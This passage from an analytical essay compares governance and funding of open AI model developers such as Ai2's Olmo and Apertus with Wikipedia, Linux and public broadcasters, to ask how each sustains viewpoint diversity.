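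On 9 October Ai2 reported that it was pretraining the next Olmo, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Ai2 didn't give the model's size. Wiggers (2026), in *Introducing Olmo-core 3*, writes that the software used to train it is meant to handle models in the trillion-parameter range. That suggests ambition, but the next Olmo may be smaller.

Ai2's news page carried nine items from August to late November. Five were about climate, satellite data, cancer research or tools for scientists, and only two were mainly about how to build language models. This fits the main funder's reported preferences, though Ai2 also did plenty of applied work before 2026.

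### What a training run costs

For comparison, the American startup Arcee AI has disclosed that its commercial model Trinity Large cost roughly $20 million, half of all the venture capital it had raised, according to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*. Arcee trained the base model on 2,048 B300 processors for 33 days. The model has about 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for each token.

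The table converts each project's figures into processor-hours. A B300 does much more work in an hour than the older processors used for BLOOM and Olmo 3, so the hours aren't equivalent.

| Project | Processor-hours | Reported cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, final run | 1.1 million | Public grant of computing time | Akiki and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 32B, all stages | 1.4 million (H100) | $2.75 million | Ettinger and colleagues |
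| Apertus, time from CSCS | Over 10 million | Public computing time | Swisscom |
| Trinity Large, base model | 1.6 million (B300) | About $20 million | The Decoder |
| Olmicro 2.7B | 21,500 (B300) | Not given | Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* |
| Olmicro 275M, pretraining | 190 (B300) | Not given | Ai2 |

Arcee's $20 million works out at about $12 per processor-hour, six times the price that Ettinger and colleagues assumed for Olmo 3. Newer processors cost more to rent, but the figure probably also covers work other than the final run. Olmo's figure leaves most of that work out. Ai2 estimates that in some cases 82% of a training effort goes on exploration, such as trying out mixtures of data. If that was true of Olmo 3, its $2.75 million was only 18% of the computing bill:

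*$2.75 million / 0.18 ≈ $15 million*

At that price, the NSF and Nvidia money would pay for about ten such efforts over five years if Ai2 bought nothing else. But the money also has to support researchers at several universities and models that handle images. Ai2 can probably afford a respectable new model every year or so, but it can't compete with companies that spend billions.

Publishing the exploratory work could help the alternative outlast the institution that built it. Another developer can use Ai2's data, checkpoints and methods without paying to repeat its failed experiments. Google recently recreated the training of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on its own processors, so a developer with the money and a reason to repeat Ai2's work can do so without Ai2's staff or Nvidia's hardware.

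Companies may have a commercial reason to supply open-weight models. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) argues that businesses need models they can audit and run on their own systems, with clear information about data and licences. But it isn't clear that a startup that spends half its capital on one model will outlast a nonprofit.

### How funding steers a developer's choices

An institute with a general annual grant decides what to study. Suppose a researcher at Ai2 wants to know whether keeping more sermons in the training text changes a model's moral answers. With general funding she has to persuade her colleagues, but if every grant pays for a named project, she has to persuade a funder, and one that wants better climate forecasts will probably turn her down. Clark told Ai2 in an interview that being a nonprofit lets the institute work on problems with no short-term payoff,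 which is harder to do with project grants.

They can also be more secure, because a donor can cancel annual support at the end of any year, while the OMAI award runs for five years. And a funder that cared about pluralism could pay for the study of sermons directly.

BigScience, EleutherAI and Apertus each relied on a different kind of support. BigScience's grant of computing time covered one project, and because the workshop never became a legal entity, no organisation existed to maintain BLOOM or apply for a second grant. EleutherAI had donors and became an institute, but it shifted some of its effort from building bigger models to studying them. Apertus has the most secure support, since Switzerland's universities and supercomputing centre existed before the model and don't depend on its success. Its developers have already released a second version, though a future government could still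 cut these institutions' budgets.

| Support | Documented or reported effect | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Grant of computing time (BigScience) | The supercomputer's schedule set the deadline for the training text | French sources got more space because France supplied the computer |
| Company donations (EleutherAI) | None known | Staff favour projects that sponsors can use |
| General, then project money from Allen's foundation (Ai2) | A shift towards applied work, according to unnamed people | Fewer or smaller Olmo models |
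| NSF and Nvidia (Ai2) | The Olmo team consults scientists about what they need | Other users' needs get less attention |
| Google's climate grant (Ai2) | Ai2 develops a Google weather model | More of Ai2's staff move to applied projects |
| Public institutions (Apertus) | None known beyond the project's public aims | Developers avoid answers that might embarrass a public body |

Google's grant to Ai2 is the clearest case of funding determining what an institution works on. *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Google is giving about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits. The public will benefit because Ai2 will release the training code, but Ai2 can't use the money for Olmo.

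The documented effects of funding all concern schedules and subjects. There is no evidence in these accounts that a funder asked for a change in a model's political or moral answers. Funders are more likely to affect pluralism by deciding whether anyone can build an unusual model.

Public computing time doesn't guarantee public control either. ITPro's *OVHcloud launches European-trained open source AI model* describes a small model that OVHcloud, a French cloud company, trained on three European supercomputers, including Jean Zay, which BigScience used to train BLOOM.

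### Nvidia's support after Huang

Ai2's dependence on Nvidia became a more pressing concern on 12 November 2026, when Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned. The company made its finance chief, Colette Kress, interim chief executive. Onmanorama's *Nvidia CEO and co-founder Jensen Huang steps down* (2026) reports that Huang had helped finance the AI industry by investing Nvidia's cash in cloud providers, suppliers and the biggest labs. He had also joined Hajishirzi on a panel about open models in March, while she was still at Ai2.

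Nvidia has shown no sign so far of withdrawing from OMAI. Its new chairman, Harvey Jones, said he expected customer commitments and product plans to continue without interruption, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia names CFO Colette Kress interim CEO after Jensen Huang's resignation*. That assurance doesn't directly cover research funding, but Ai2's later announcements mention no change, and the cluster is already running. The greater risk is that Nvidia won't renew its support when the five years end.

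Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep supporting Olmo, because people who learn to train models on its processors may later buy more of them. But it can also attract these customers in other ways, including through the open model it is developing with the Nemotron Coalition. Huang's successor could decide that Nvidia doesn't need to pay for Olmo as well.

### OpenAI and the limits of legal form

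OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. In 2019 it created a company under the nonprofit's control, with a limit on investors' profits, because it wanted far more money for computing than donors would give. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the biggest investor, offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

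In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that its nonprofit give up control of the company. It abandoned that plan in May 2025 after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October 2025 it adopted a structure in which the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the company. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation kept the right to appoint the company's directors.

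The nonprofit therefore had formal control throughout, but its board couldn't enforce its most important decision when staff and an investor opposed it. Public officials were more successful at stopping the later plan. None of these structures gave ChatGPT's users a vote on how it was trained.

Ai2 has no outside shareholders, so investors can't put the same pressure on its board. Its staff can still leave for Microsoft, as some did, and its main funder, the Allen family's foundation, can change what it pays for. Paul Allen's sister Jody sits on the board, which gives her a formal say, though there's no public evidence that she has used it to change Olmo.

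### Are small models enough?

If small models can do most of what researchers and users need, a nonprofit doesn't have to keep up with the largest companies. Ai2 made part of this case on 30 November 2026 with Olmicro, a set of five fully open base models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters. Pretraining the smallest takes about a day on eight B300 processors, and training the largest takes about a week on 128.

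Olmicro is meant to do for newer model designs what Pythia did for older ones, and Ai2 released 1,707 checkpoints with it. The largest model averaged 56.5 on Ai2's tests, against 56.7 for the similarly sized SmolLM3, which was trained on more than twice as much text. A trend that Ai2 fitted to the scores of the four smaller models predicted the largest model's score to within 0.3 points, which suggests that researchers can learn something about larger models from smaller, cheaper ones.

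That could be very useful for studying pluralism. A university could pretrain about 110 versions of the smallest Olmicro with the processor time Ai2 needed for the largest, each on a different mix of text, to find out which sources and filters change a model's behavior. But the trend predicts scores on tests of ability, and political stances may not follow a similar trend. A 275-million-parameter model might also answer most questions about rent control at random, so researchers would have to confirm any promising result with larger models.

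Small models also have practical uses. OVHcloud's model has 7 billion parameters and runs on an ordinary desktop processor. The French search engine Qwant already uses it and reportedly gets answers 20% faster than before, at a third of the running cost. Lambert is most excited about medium-sized open models trained for specific tasks, which he thinks can work alongside the leading models at a lower price.

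OVHcloud's chief executive, Octave Klaba, says the cost of training has fallen by a factor of 20 in three years. He has a commercial interest in that claim, but if costs fell that much again, repeating Olmo 3's $2.75 million training would cost about $140,000. Many more universities, charities and churches could then afford a model of that quality. But the leading companies would benefit from the same savings, and users would expect better models by then.

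How much a model's capability matters depends on the job. A religious school might be happy with a small model that explains the school's faith well and runs on its own computers. But its pupils would probably still take questions about homework, health and politics to a more capable chatbot, and would get that chatbot's outlook along with the answers.

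## What Wikipedia and Linux show about viewpoint diversity

Some noncommercial projects have lasted for decades and reached huge numbers of people. Volunteers have written Wikipedia since 2001, and it is one of the ten most visited websites in the world. Linux, which Linus Torvalds started in 1991, runs most web servers and, as part of Android, most smartphones. Wikipedia is the better guide to viewpoint diversity because its articles deal directly with political and moral disputes, while Linux better shows what happens when anyone may copy and change a shared work.

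### How Wikipedia's editors settle disputes

Suppose a reader changes Wikipedia's article on assisted dying to say that legalising it is humane. The neutral point of view rule forbids stating a contested opinion as fact, so someone will probably delete the sentence or attribute the claim to the people who make it. Other rules require reliable published sources and forbid editors from adding their own research. The article should describe each significant view in proportion to its prominence in those sources.

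If editors keep undoing one another's changes, they are supposed to argue on the article's talk page, which anyone can read. Volunteer administrators can lock the page or block people from editing.

Wikipedia aims for one article that reports several views, which is close to Overton pluralism. *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?* (Greenstein and Zhu, 2018) cites a dispute over gun control in which neither camp persuaded the other, but the two agreed on how to word each side's position.

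Wikipedia also has more than 300 language editions, which share basic principles but write their own policies and choose their own administrators. Their accounts of the same event can differ. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) cites research on articles about the 1995 killings at Srebrenica. The Dutch article focused on the town's fall and the English one on the massacre. The Bosnian article called the killings genocide, while an early Serbian version played them down. But someone who reads only Serbian can't easily compare these accounts.

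### Wikipedia and Britannica

Greenstein and Zhu compared Wikipedia with Encyclopaedia Britannica, whose editors commission articles from experts. They matched 3,918 pairs of articles on US politics, all from 8 June 2012, and searched them for 1,000 phrases that one party's members of Congress use more than the other's, such as "death tax" and "estate tax". An article's slant is negative if its phrases are more typical of Democrats and positive if more typical of Republicans. Its bias is its slant without the sign. Two articles with slants of −0.3 and 0.3 therefore have an average slant of zero but an average bias of 0.3.

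Wikipedia and Britannica both leaned Democratic, Wikipedia slightly more so. Their slant differed significantly in only four of 23 subject categories. Wikipedia's articles were more Democratic on civil rights, corporations and government, and more Republican on immigration. They also had more bias overall, but they averaged 4,113 words to Britannica's 1,778, which gave them more room for partisan phrases. The two encyclopedias hardly differed in bias per word.

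Wikipedia articles with more revisions had less bias. Doubling the number of revisions was associated with a 0.01 fall in bias, and doubling an article's length with a 0.02 rise, so an article that doubles in length needs about four times as many revisions to stay equally neutral. The average article had 1,924 revisions by 839 people and was still more biased than Britannica, though the most heavily revised articles were about as neutral.

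Greenstein and Zhu compared different articles on a single day, so they didn't observe whether revision made any particular article more neutral. According to Wikipedia's article *Ideological bias on Wikipedia*, another study they published in 2012 found that revision had changed individual articles little, and that the average had moved towards the centre mainly because newer articles contained opposing points of view. This kind of balance helps a reader much less, because the one article they read may still be slanted even if the encyclopedia is neutral on average.

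The measure also treats the midpoint between two American parties as neutral, so an article that left out socialists and religious pacifists could still score zero.

### When opponents edit together

Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017), in *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, examined whether politically mixed groups write better articles. They used English Wikipedia's records up to December 2016 for about 21,000 articles on politics, 162,000 on social issues and 50,000 on science. They gave each editor a score from −1 to 1 according to how much text the person had added to articles about American liberalism and American conservatism. A group's polarisation was the variance of its members' scores:

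*polarisation = average of (editor's score − group's average score)<sup>2</sup>*

Four editors who score −0.8, −0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 have a polarisation of 0.64, while four who all score zero have the same average but no polarisation.

More polarised groups produced better articles on all three subjects, according to a program that grades quality. For politics, a one-unit rise in polarisation multiplied the odds of a higher grade by nearly 19, against about 2 for social issues and slightly less for science. The figure for politics sounds enormous, but one unit is the whole possible range, from a group with identical scores to one split evenly between the two extremes. The variance across all editors of political articles was only 0.04. If the calculation used the raw variance, a group as mixed as that would have about 12% better odds than a uniform one:

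*19<sup>0.04</sup> ≈ 1.12*

Talk pages suggest how mixed groups do better. The most polarised third of groups discussed a slightly narrower range of topics than the least polarised third, but used a wider vocabulary. Polarised groups argued more, but with less abuse, and cited Wikipedia's rules more often, especially those on neutrality and original research. In a survey, one editor described an intense conflict over an article about homosexuality and admitted that it had improved the article. When a lone editor challenged a group who agreed with one another, conflicts were nastier and often ended in bans.

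There are reasons to be cautious about these results. The program graded general quality, not fairness, and matched human graders exactly only 63% of the time. The political scores are also rough, since a liberal who spends years correcting articles about conservatives would count as a conservative. Among 28 Americans who reported their party loyalties, the correlation between those loyalties and the scores was only 0.35. Editors also chose what to work on, so the results may arise because people who tolerate opponents are better editors.

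Mixed groups don't always form by themselves. *Wikipedia and Westminster* (2020), a study of articles about British members of parliament, found that editors were mildly polarised by party in which politicians they preferred to work on, and that the sources cited in the articles were mildly polarised too.

### Who writes and who decides

Open editing doesn't spread the work evenly. Greenstein and Zhu cite a study of Wikipedia's article on the 2007 Virginia Tech shooting, in which the most active 10% of contributors wrote more than 60% of the text. They also note that Wikipedia covers subjects traditionally associated with women in less depth than those associated with men. Editors can't easily correct that kind of gap by arguing on talk pages, because an article that nobody has started has no talk page.

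Authority can also become concentrated. Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, tested the sociologist Robert Michels's "iron law of oligarchy", which holds that a small group of early members comes to dominate any large membership organisation. They studied 683 of the largest wikis hosted by Wikia, from 2004 to 2010. As a wiki gained contributors, it became less likely to appoint new administrators. Existing administrators did more of the administrative work and undid more edits by experienced contributors.

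These wikis let anyone join, as Wikipedia does, so open membership evidently isn't enough to keep power widely shared. They were not editions of Wikipedia, though, and some were much more democratic than average.

### The capture of Croatian Wikipedia

Between about 2011 and 2020, a small group of administrators controlled Croatian Wikipedia and filled it with far-right bias and disinformation. From 2017 to 2020, its article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp run by Croatia's fascist wartime regime, described the camp as a "collection and labor camp". The article gave known deniers' much lower death tolls the same weight as historians' figures. It could look neutral because it reported more than one view. Whoever decides which views are reasonable can misuse that power without appearing to exclude anyone.

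Kharazian and colleagues interviewed 15 people to find out why this happened to the Croatian edition and not the Serbian one, which started in the same month and faced similar nationalist pressure. Serbian Wikipedia's founders shared power readily. Anyone who edited for a month could become an administrator, and after two months a bureaucrat, the role that appoints and removes administrators. One editor recalled an even split between liberals and right-wingers. The edition also adopted rules for removing administrators and let only established accounts vote, which made it harder to rig elections with fake accounts.

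The founders of Croatian Wikipedia drifted away between 2005 and 2007, and for a time one member of the group that replaced them was practically the only active bureaucrat. Another leading member made his friends administrators and gave allies access to the technical data that exposes people using several accounts. The group made decisions in private chats and blocked its critics. One editor who pointed out the site's far-right bias was blocked for hate speech. The site had no written policy on blocking, and its page about administrators described no way to remove one.

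Dissatisfied editors could move to the Serbo-Croatian edition, which is older than the national ones and serves speakers of all the region's closely related standard languages. Interviewees described it as a refuge from nationalist disputes. It has more than twice as many articles as the Croatian edition, but it averaged only 40 active editors a month, compared with 181 for the Croatian edition. One Croatian editor called it "invisible" because search engines favour the national editions. Users could have the same trouble finding an alternative chatbot built by a community.

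Volunteers were mainly responsible for ending the takeover. Editors described the abuses in public discussions on a site shared by all of Wikipedia's language editions, while journalists and historians criticised the content. By 2020, many of the administrators had lost their powers, and Wikipedia had banned the worst offenders. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, did not publish its own assessment until 2021. Newly elected administrators then added basic rules on administrator conduct, but a policy on blocking users was still only a proposal in October 2022.

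Outsiders could scrutinize the Croatian edition because it belonged to a larger project. The edition had plainly broken that project's principles, and the project had elected volunteers, called stewards, whose powers cover every edition. Even so, the correction took about a decade. Editors have made similar complaints about several other editions, including the Azerbaijani one.

Kharazian and colleagues compare only two editions, so they can't separate the effects of open recruitment, formal rules, and Serbian Wikipedia's larger pool of speakers. But the comparison does show that two communities with the same software and founding principles can end up with very different content because of how they distribute power. This is better evidence that governance matters than any existing comparison of language models.

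### How Linux works

Linux is a kernel, the core part of an operating system that controls the hardware and divides the processor and memory among programs. Developers send proposed changes to maintainers, each responsible for an area such as networking or sound. A maintainer who accepts a change signs it off and passes it on. Torvalds decides what goes into the official version, and no vote can overrule him. His personal plans can also affect the timetable. It's FOSS's *Linux 7.4's Merge Window is Huge* reports that he warned his family holiday might delay the next version by a week, though it didn't.

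Participation in Linux kernel development is at a record level. Version 7.3, released on 18 October 2026, contained 18,765 changes from 3,021 developers, 807 of them first-time contributors, according to Linuxiac's *Linux Kernel 7.3 Is Out with New FailFS, Scheduler Changes, and More*.

Most of these people are not hobbyists. In *Development statistics for 6.19*, Corbet (2026) traced changes in February's release to 227 known employers. Developers known to have no employer made 3.9% of the changes, and developers whose employer was unknown made another 9.8%. The table compares the changes a company's employees wrote with the sign-offs they gave to other people's changes.

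| Employer | Share of changes written | Share of sign-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Google | 7.7% | 9.9% |
| Red Hat | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Meta | 2.6% | 11.8% |
| Arm | 1.4% | 8.9% |

Meta and Arm have far more influence on Linux than their own changes alone would give them, because they employ maintainers who handle a lot of other people's work. Five maintainers gave about a quarter of all sign-offs. No company comes close to a majority, so Linux is a good example of rivals sharing control of something they all need, but not of the public having control.

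More contributors can also make the maintainers' judgement more important. Open Source Watch's *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever* quotes Jakub Kicinski, a networking maintainer, saying that he and his colleagues are "completely overwhelmed". He estimated that a third to a half of the changes submitted for the next version of the networking code were low-priority fixes and tidying produced with AI. A community that invites the public to write training examples for a chatbot could be overwhelmed in the same way, and whoever sorts through the submissions would then have most of the power.

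### Forking and the variety it produces

Linux's licence lets anyone copy the code, change it and release the result under the same terms. Starting a separate version this way is called forking. The option to fork limits Torvalds's authority, because developers who can't accept his decisions can continue without him.

Few people need to go that far. Hundreds of distributions, such as Debian and Fedora, combine the kernel with their own choice of other software, and many also modify the kernel. Each adopts new versions on its own schedule. In 2014, some Debian users who objected to systemd, a program that starts and manages other programs, announced a fork without it called Devuan. Developers can settle other disagreements by making the kernel adjustable. Its sched_ext feature lets them install their own rules for allocating processor time, much as a steerable chatbot lets users change the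 views it expresses without retraining it.

This variety is real, but it is weak evidence about viewpoint diversity. People who disagree about abortion can agree that a computer shouldn't crash, and they can test whether it does. A seminary and a trade union could run the same Linux distribution without compromising their beliefs.

Chatbots fine-tuned from a company's base model can inherit its leanings on political and moral issues. Olmo 3's base model, for example, already leaned one way on welfare and migration before it was trained to be an assistant. Linux distributions also share a base, but the most important difference is that their kernel contains no views on issues such as assisted dying.

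Wikipedia's licence also permits copying, but its forks have had little success. Shi and colleagues mention attempts to create politically slanted alternatives and say none is a viable substitute. They think this helps explain why opponents cooperate. Someone who wants to influence what the public reads about climate change has to work on the same article as people who disagree.

This complicates the case for giving every community its own model. The freedom to leave protects a minority from a hostile majority, a protection Croatian editors badly needed. But if conservatives and liberals each train a separate chatbot, neither group has to answer the other's objections, and the variety of models may grow while each one describes opposing views less fairly.

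### Why models are harder to edit

A Wikipedia editor can change one sentence, and everyone can see exactly what changed. If the edit is bad, anyone can restore the old wording in seconds. Kernel developers can often remove a faulty change while keeping later ones. Copying the text or code costs almost nothing.

To correct what a model says about assisted dying, its developer has to train it again, because the weights contain no sentence on the subject that anyone could edit. Retraining costs money and, as Bhatia and colleagues' experiments showed, can shift answers that nobody meant to change. Going back to an earlier checkpoint removes an unwanted change but also removes everything useful the model has learned since.

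A community could still use Wikipedia's methods on the documents that shape a model, such as a charter or a collection of example answers. People on both sides of the assisted-dying debate could write a joint answer, cite sources, discuss it in public and keep a record of every revision. The developer would include the agreed text in the next round of training and test whether the model had learned it, and whether its answers on abortion or disability had changed too.

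Existing projects have adopted only part of this. BigScience's charter gave members the right to object but no procedure for settling objections. The Apertus team surveyed residents but retains control of the Swiss charter. The case of Croatian Wikipedia suggests that projects should also have a way to remove the people in charge and a right of appeal to someone those people didn't appoint.

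## What public broadcasting shows about viewpoint diversity

Paid staff would build a public chatbot, largely with public money, and most of its users would never help to make it. Public broadcasters have worked in much the same way for about a century, and many have a legal duty to carry a range of opinion. That makes them a closer comparison than Wikipedia for a project like Apertus.

### One broadcaster or several

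A media system has internal pluralism when one outlet carries many views, as Wikipedia does in its single shared article on a topic. It has external pluralism when several outlets each carry their own view. According to the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, media pluralism in Europe first meant internal pluralism within public broadcasting, and external pluralism became a policy aim after countries opened their media markets. Greece has both kinds. Euromedia Research Group's *Rules and practices on internal pluralism* describes a public broadcaster that includes several views by default and commercial channels that mostly keep to one political line.

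The BBC is the best-known example of internal pluralism. It operates under a Royal Charter and gets much of its money from a licence fee that households pay. Ministers set the fee for several years at a time and choose the chair of the BBC's board. The BBC promises in its editorial guidelines that "no significant strand of thought is knowingly unreflected or under-represented". In a 2007 review for the BBC, John Bridcut criticised the habit of balancing two opposing sides like a seesaw. He proposed a wagon wheel instead, with many spokes of opinion, and the BBC put his recommendations into its editorial policy.

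The Dutch system was designed for external pluralism. From the 1920s, Catholics, Protestants, socialists and others founded their own broadcasting associations. Their successors still make programmes for shared public channels, which the umbrella organisation NPO coordinates. A separate body supplies the main news. A new group that recruits enough paying members can apply to join. Funding comes from the state budget and advertising.

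The Dutch government now wants to end this arrangement. A minister has told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, by letter that the associations will merge into four broadcasting houses, in a system closed to new organisations but "more open to new voices". Each house will be a foundation and will have to show that it has roots in the parts of society it serves and explain how it makes room for missing perspectives. *Motie van de leden Nanninga en Martens-America* (2026), a motion by two members of parliament, notes that the change can start in 2029 only if parliament deals with the bill by summer 2027. Otherwise it may have to wait until 2034. Under the new rules, a group that feels ignored would have to persuade an existing house to take up its views, because it could no longer recruit members and apply for a place of its own.

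### Why competing channels can end up alike

In 1952 the economist Peter Steiner showed why more competitors may not mean more variety. Suppose 600 of 1,000 viewers want programmes of type A, 250 want type B and 150 want type C. Three competing channels depend on advertising, so each wants the largest audience it can get. The first chooses A. The second would get 250 viewers by showing B but 300 by splitting the audience for A, so it also chooses A. A third channel would get only 200 viewers from A, so it chooses B, and nobody serves the 150 people who want C. A single owner of all three channels who aimed to serve everyone would offer A, B and C.

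The result depends on the assumptions that viewers watch their favourite type of programme or switch off, channels showing the same type split its audience equally, all programmes cost the same, and advertisers value all viewers equally.

Subscriptions change the outcome because a channel's income then depends on how much people will pay. Suppose advertisers pay $1 per viewer, and only fans of C will subscribe, at $3 each. A channel for C now earns $450, so it gets made, but the other two channels still earn the most by splitting the fans of A, which leaves the 250 fans of B without a channel instead.

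| Arrangement | Channels | Viewers on each | Viewers with nothing to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three competitors, advertising only | A, A, B | 300, 300, 250 | 150 |
| One owner who aims to serve everyone | A, B, C | 600, 250, 150 | 0 |
| Three competitors, fans of C subscribe | A, A, C | 300, 300, 150 | 250 |

Adding channels also weakens the result. With advertising alone, a fourth channel would choose A again, a fifth would do equally well with A or C, and with six channels at least one would serve C. *Policy Discourse and Broadcast Practice* cites an estimate, reprinted in 1980, that the United States could support six national networks at most and more realistically four. So at that time, fans of C might well have had no channel serving them. Cable and the internet have since removed most of that limit.

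Single ownership doesn't guarantee variety either. The same work describes how people often watch the "least objectionable" programme instead of switching off. If fans of B and C would put up with A, an owner who cared only about audience size could reach all 1,000 viewers by showing only A.

Steiner's model fits developers' spending better than it fits their models' answers, because his types were kinds of programme rather than opinions, and a chatbot can give different people different answers at once. For example, three companies might all pay to improve coding for the 600 before any of them pays for religious texts for the 150.

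### Whose opinions the BBC carried

The BBC has the aim that Steiner's single owner needs, but it may not achieve it. The BBC Trust, then its governing body, asked Cardiff University to check whether coverage had become more like a wagon wheel. For the *BBC Breadth of Opinion Review*, Wahl-Jorgensen, Sambrook and colleagues studied weekday coverage of immigration, religion and Britain's relationship with Europe between 15 October and 15 November in both 2007 and 2012. They recorded 2,165 sources (people or groups quoted or cited) from 500 television, radio and online stories, with a maximum of 16 per story.

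| Share of sources | 2007 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians and their spokespeople | 49.4% | 54.8% |
| The same, in stories about Europe only | 65% | 79.2% |
| Members of the public | 11.3% | 8.6% |
| Academics and other experts | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Trade unions | 1.4% | 0% |

*Rethinking balance and impartiality in journalism* (Wahl-Jorgensen, Berry and colleagues, 2017) concludes that the BBC tried to change its approach and failed. In the BBC's coverage of Europe, Labour and the Conservatives supplied 86% of the sources with a known party in 2007 and 75% in 2012. Members of the public tended to appear late in a story, after politicians had framed the issue. One long online report about migration quoted four sources but still alternated between two sides: the minister, then the opposition spokesman, then a centre-left think tank, then a group that campaigns against immigration.

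Counting sources is an imperfect way to measure opinion, as the researchers acknowledge. The anti-EU party UKIP's share of party sources fell from 2.7% to 1.4%, but Conservatives often expressed similar views on air. Each sample also covered only one month, so that month's events affected who appeared. *BBC 'Could Do More' To Improve Balance* (4rfv, 2013) reports that the BBC Trust itself reached a more favourable verdict, finding a "broad and impressive" range of opinion but too little from outside mainstream politics. Both judgements could be right, because the BBC's phone-in programme and website carried views that its main news programmes left out.

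Wahl-Jorgensen and colleagues found that party politicians also dominated on the commercially funded ITV and Channel 4, so public funding doesn't seem to be the cause. But it may have made the BBC more cautious. Robert Peston, then a BBC editor, said the BBC was so anxious about seeming left-wing that it often veered in a pro-establishment direction. If he was right, the BBC's critics influenced its coverage without giving orders.

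More recent studies show how hard it is to decide what a fair share of coverage is. According to Nation.Cymru, Cardiff researchers counted 37 references to Reform UK and 25 to the Conservatives on the main evening bulletins of the BBC and ITV in September 2025, although the Conservatives were the official opposition. The New Statesman (2025) reported that the BBC had defended its coverage of Reform by saying the party was "setting the political weather". The fair share would differ depending on whether it was based on seats in parliament, votes, opinion polls or newsworthiness.

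Trying to be balanced can also keep broadcasters from checking claims. *70 per cent of politician claims receive little or no scrutiny* reports another Cardiff study, which found that over 70% of politicians' claims on television news during the 2026 campaign for the Welsh parliament got little or no scrutiny. The researchers blamed the impartiality rules. A chatbot could make the same mistake by setting out both parties' claims about a tax without saying which figures are wrong.

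Even so, British broadcasters compare well with newspapers, which have no duty to be balanced and mostly take their own political line. David Deacon, who led the research, says in Loughborough University's *New analysis reveals 2024 General Election coverage was out of sync* that the squeeze on smaller parties has always been more evident in the press than on television. Many newspapers therefore gave small parties less room than a few broadcasters with a duty to be impartial.

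### How governments and funders gain control

Journalists at Moldova's state broadcaster, Teleradio-Moldova, took their country to the European Court of Human Rights over political censorship. In September 2009 the court ruled in their favour. It found that news programmes had favoured the president and government and given the opposition too little airtime. Moldovan law had not guaranteed political balance among the broadcaster's managers and supervisors, so the ruling party could control the broadcaster. The Council of Europe's *Background Information* cites the judgment as establishing that states should protect public media from political control.

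Capture isn't always easy to see. Hanretty (2012), in *Public service broadcasting's continued rude health*, points out that where several parties share power, political control can produce an overly rigid division of airtime among them. Such a broadcaster would look balanced to anyone who counted each party's minutes, but people outside those parties would hardly appear.

Participation can also lead to capture. *The Political Independence of Public Service Broadcasters* (Hanretty, 2009) reports that Sweden's public broadcaster responded to demands for more worker participation, which led to a takeover by the radical left and then to a government reorganisation. A public model governed by its contributors could face a similar risk, since the people who turn up to vote may have much stronger opinions than the people who use the model.

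Private donors bring other pressures. *Public Media Autonomy and Accountability* (Benson, Powers and Neff, 2017) describes three scandals at PBS, the American public television service. In one, the foundation of an investor who was lobbying states to abolish public employees' pensions paid for a 2014 series about the cost of those pensions.

A government can also stop funding public broadcasting. Congress created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) in 1967 to pass federal money to public broadcasters, including more than 1,500 local stations. In July 2025 Congress withdrew the $535 million a year it had already approved for 2026 and 2027, according to Current's *CPB will dissolve following unanimous board vote* (2026). CPB let most of its staff go at the end of September. Its board voted unanimously on 10 December to dissolve the organization and announced the decision on 5 January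 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Board vote dissolves defunded Corporation for Public Broadcasting* (2026). MPR News' *Corporation for Public Broadcasting votes itself out of existence* (2026) dates the vote to 5 January.

### Which protections have evidence behind them

Hanretty has the best statistical evidence. He scored broadcasters' actual independence by how long their directors lasted and whether they lost their jobs when governments changed:

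*independence = 1 − ½ × (1 / average years in post + share of changes of government followed within six months by a new director)*

If directors last five years on average and one in ten changes of government brings a new director, the score is 0.85. If they last two years and half of all changes of government bring a new director, it is 0.5. He compared these scores with an index of 13 legal protections, such as long terms of office and limits on dismissal. In a study of 36 broadcasters, legal protection helped explain actual independence once he accounted for the size of each country's news market.

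Market size and legal protection together explained about half of the variation in broadcasters' independence, but market size mattered about twice as much. Hanretty thinks politicians could easily co-opt journalists where the news market stayed small. The BBC is very independent despite having relatively few formal guarantees. His measure covers political interference, not range of opinion, and a broadcaster free of interference can still present a narrow range of views.

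Benson and colleagues compared 12 democracies and recommend multi-year funding, because a government that sets the budget every year can punish a programme it dislikes. But they chose their best performers in advance, and two of those, Norway and Finland, had no multi-year settlement. In the US, Congress approved the Corporation for Public Broadcasting's money two years ahead, then took it back. Multi-year funding probably helps against routine pressure, but it can't stop a legislature that wants to close the institution.

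Appointment rules have somewhat better support, namely long terms, protection from dismissal and appointments by several bodies. They make up a large part of Hanretty's index, and the Moldovan case shows what can happen without them. But because he averaged all 13 items in the index, his results support the full set more than any single rule.

The case for complaints procedures rests mainly on argument. Hanretty suggests that a broadcaster's rules gain authority every time it uses them to handle a politician's complaint. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that complaints widen the range of opinion.

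Dutch membership rules gave new groups a way into public broadcasting, which benefits external pluralism, but they haven't protected the budget. Funding gradually declined after the Netherlands replaced its licence fee with government funding in 2000, and the education and culture ministry has drafted a bill to cut €100 million a year from 2027. The government accepts that this will harm programmes.

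### What a public model developer could copy

A public developer could adopt most of public broadcasting's rules about money and appointments with little change. A parliament could fund the developer's staff and computing for six years at a time, and several bodies could appoint board members for staggered terms. The board could be separate from the managers, as the Council of Europe recommends for broadcasters. At Apertus, a separate board could overrule the team that wrote the charter.

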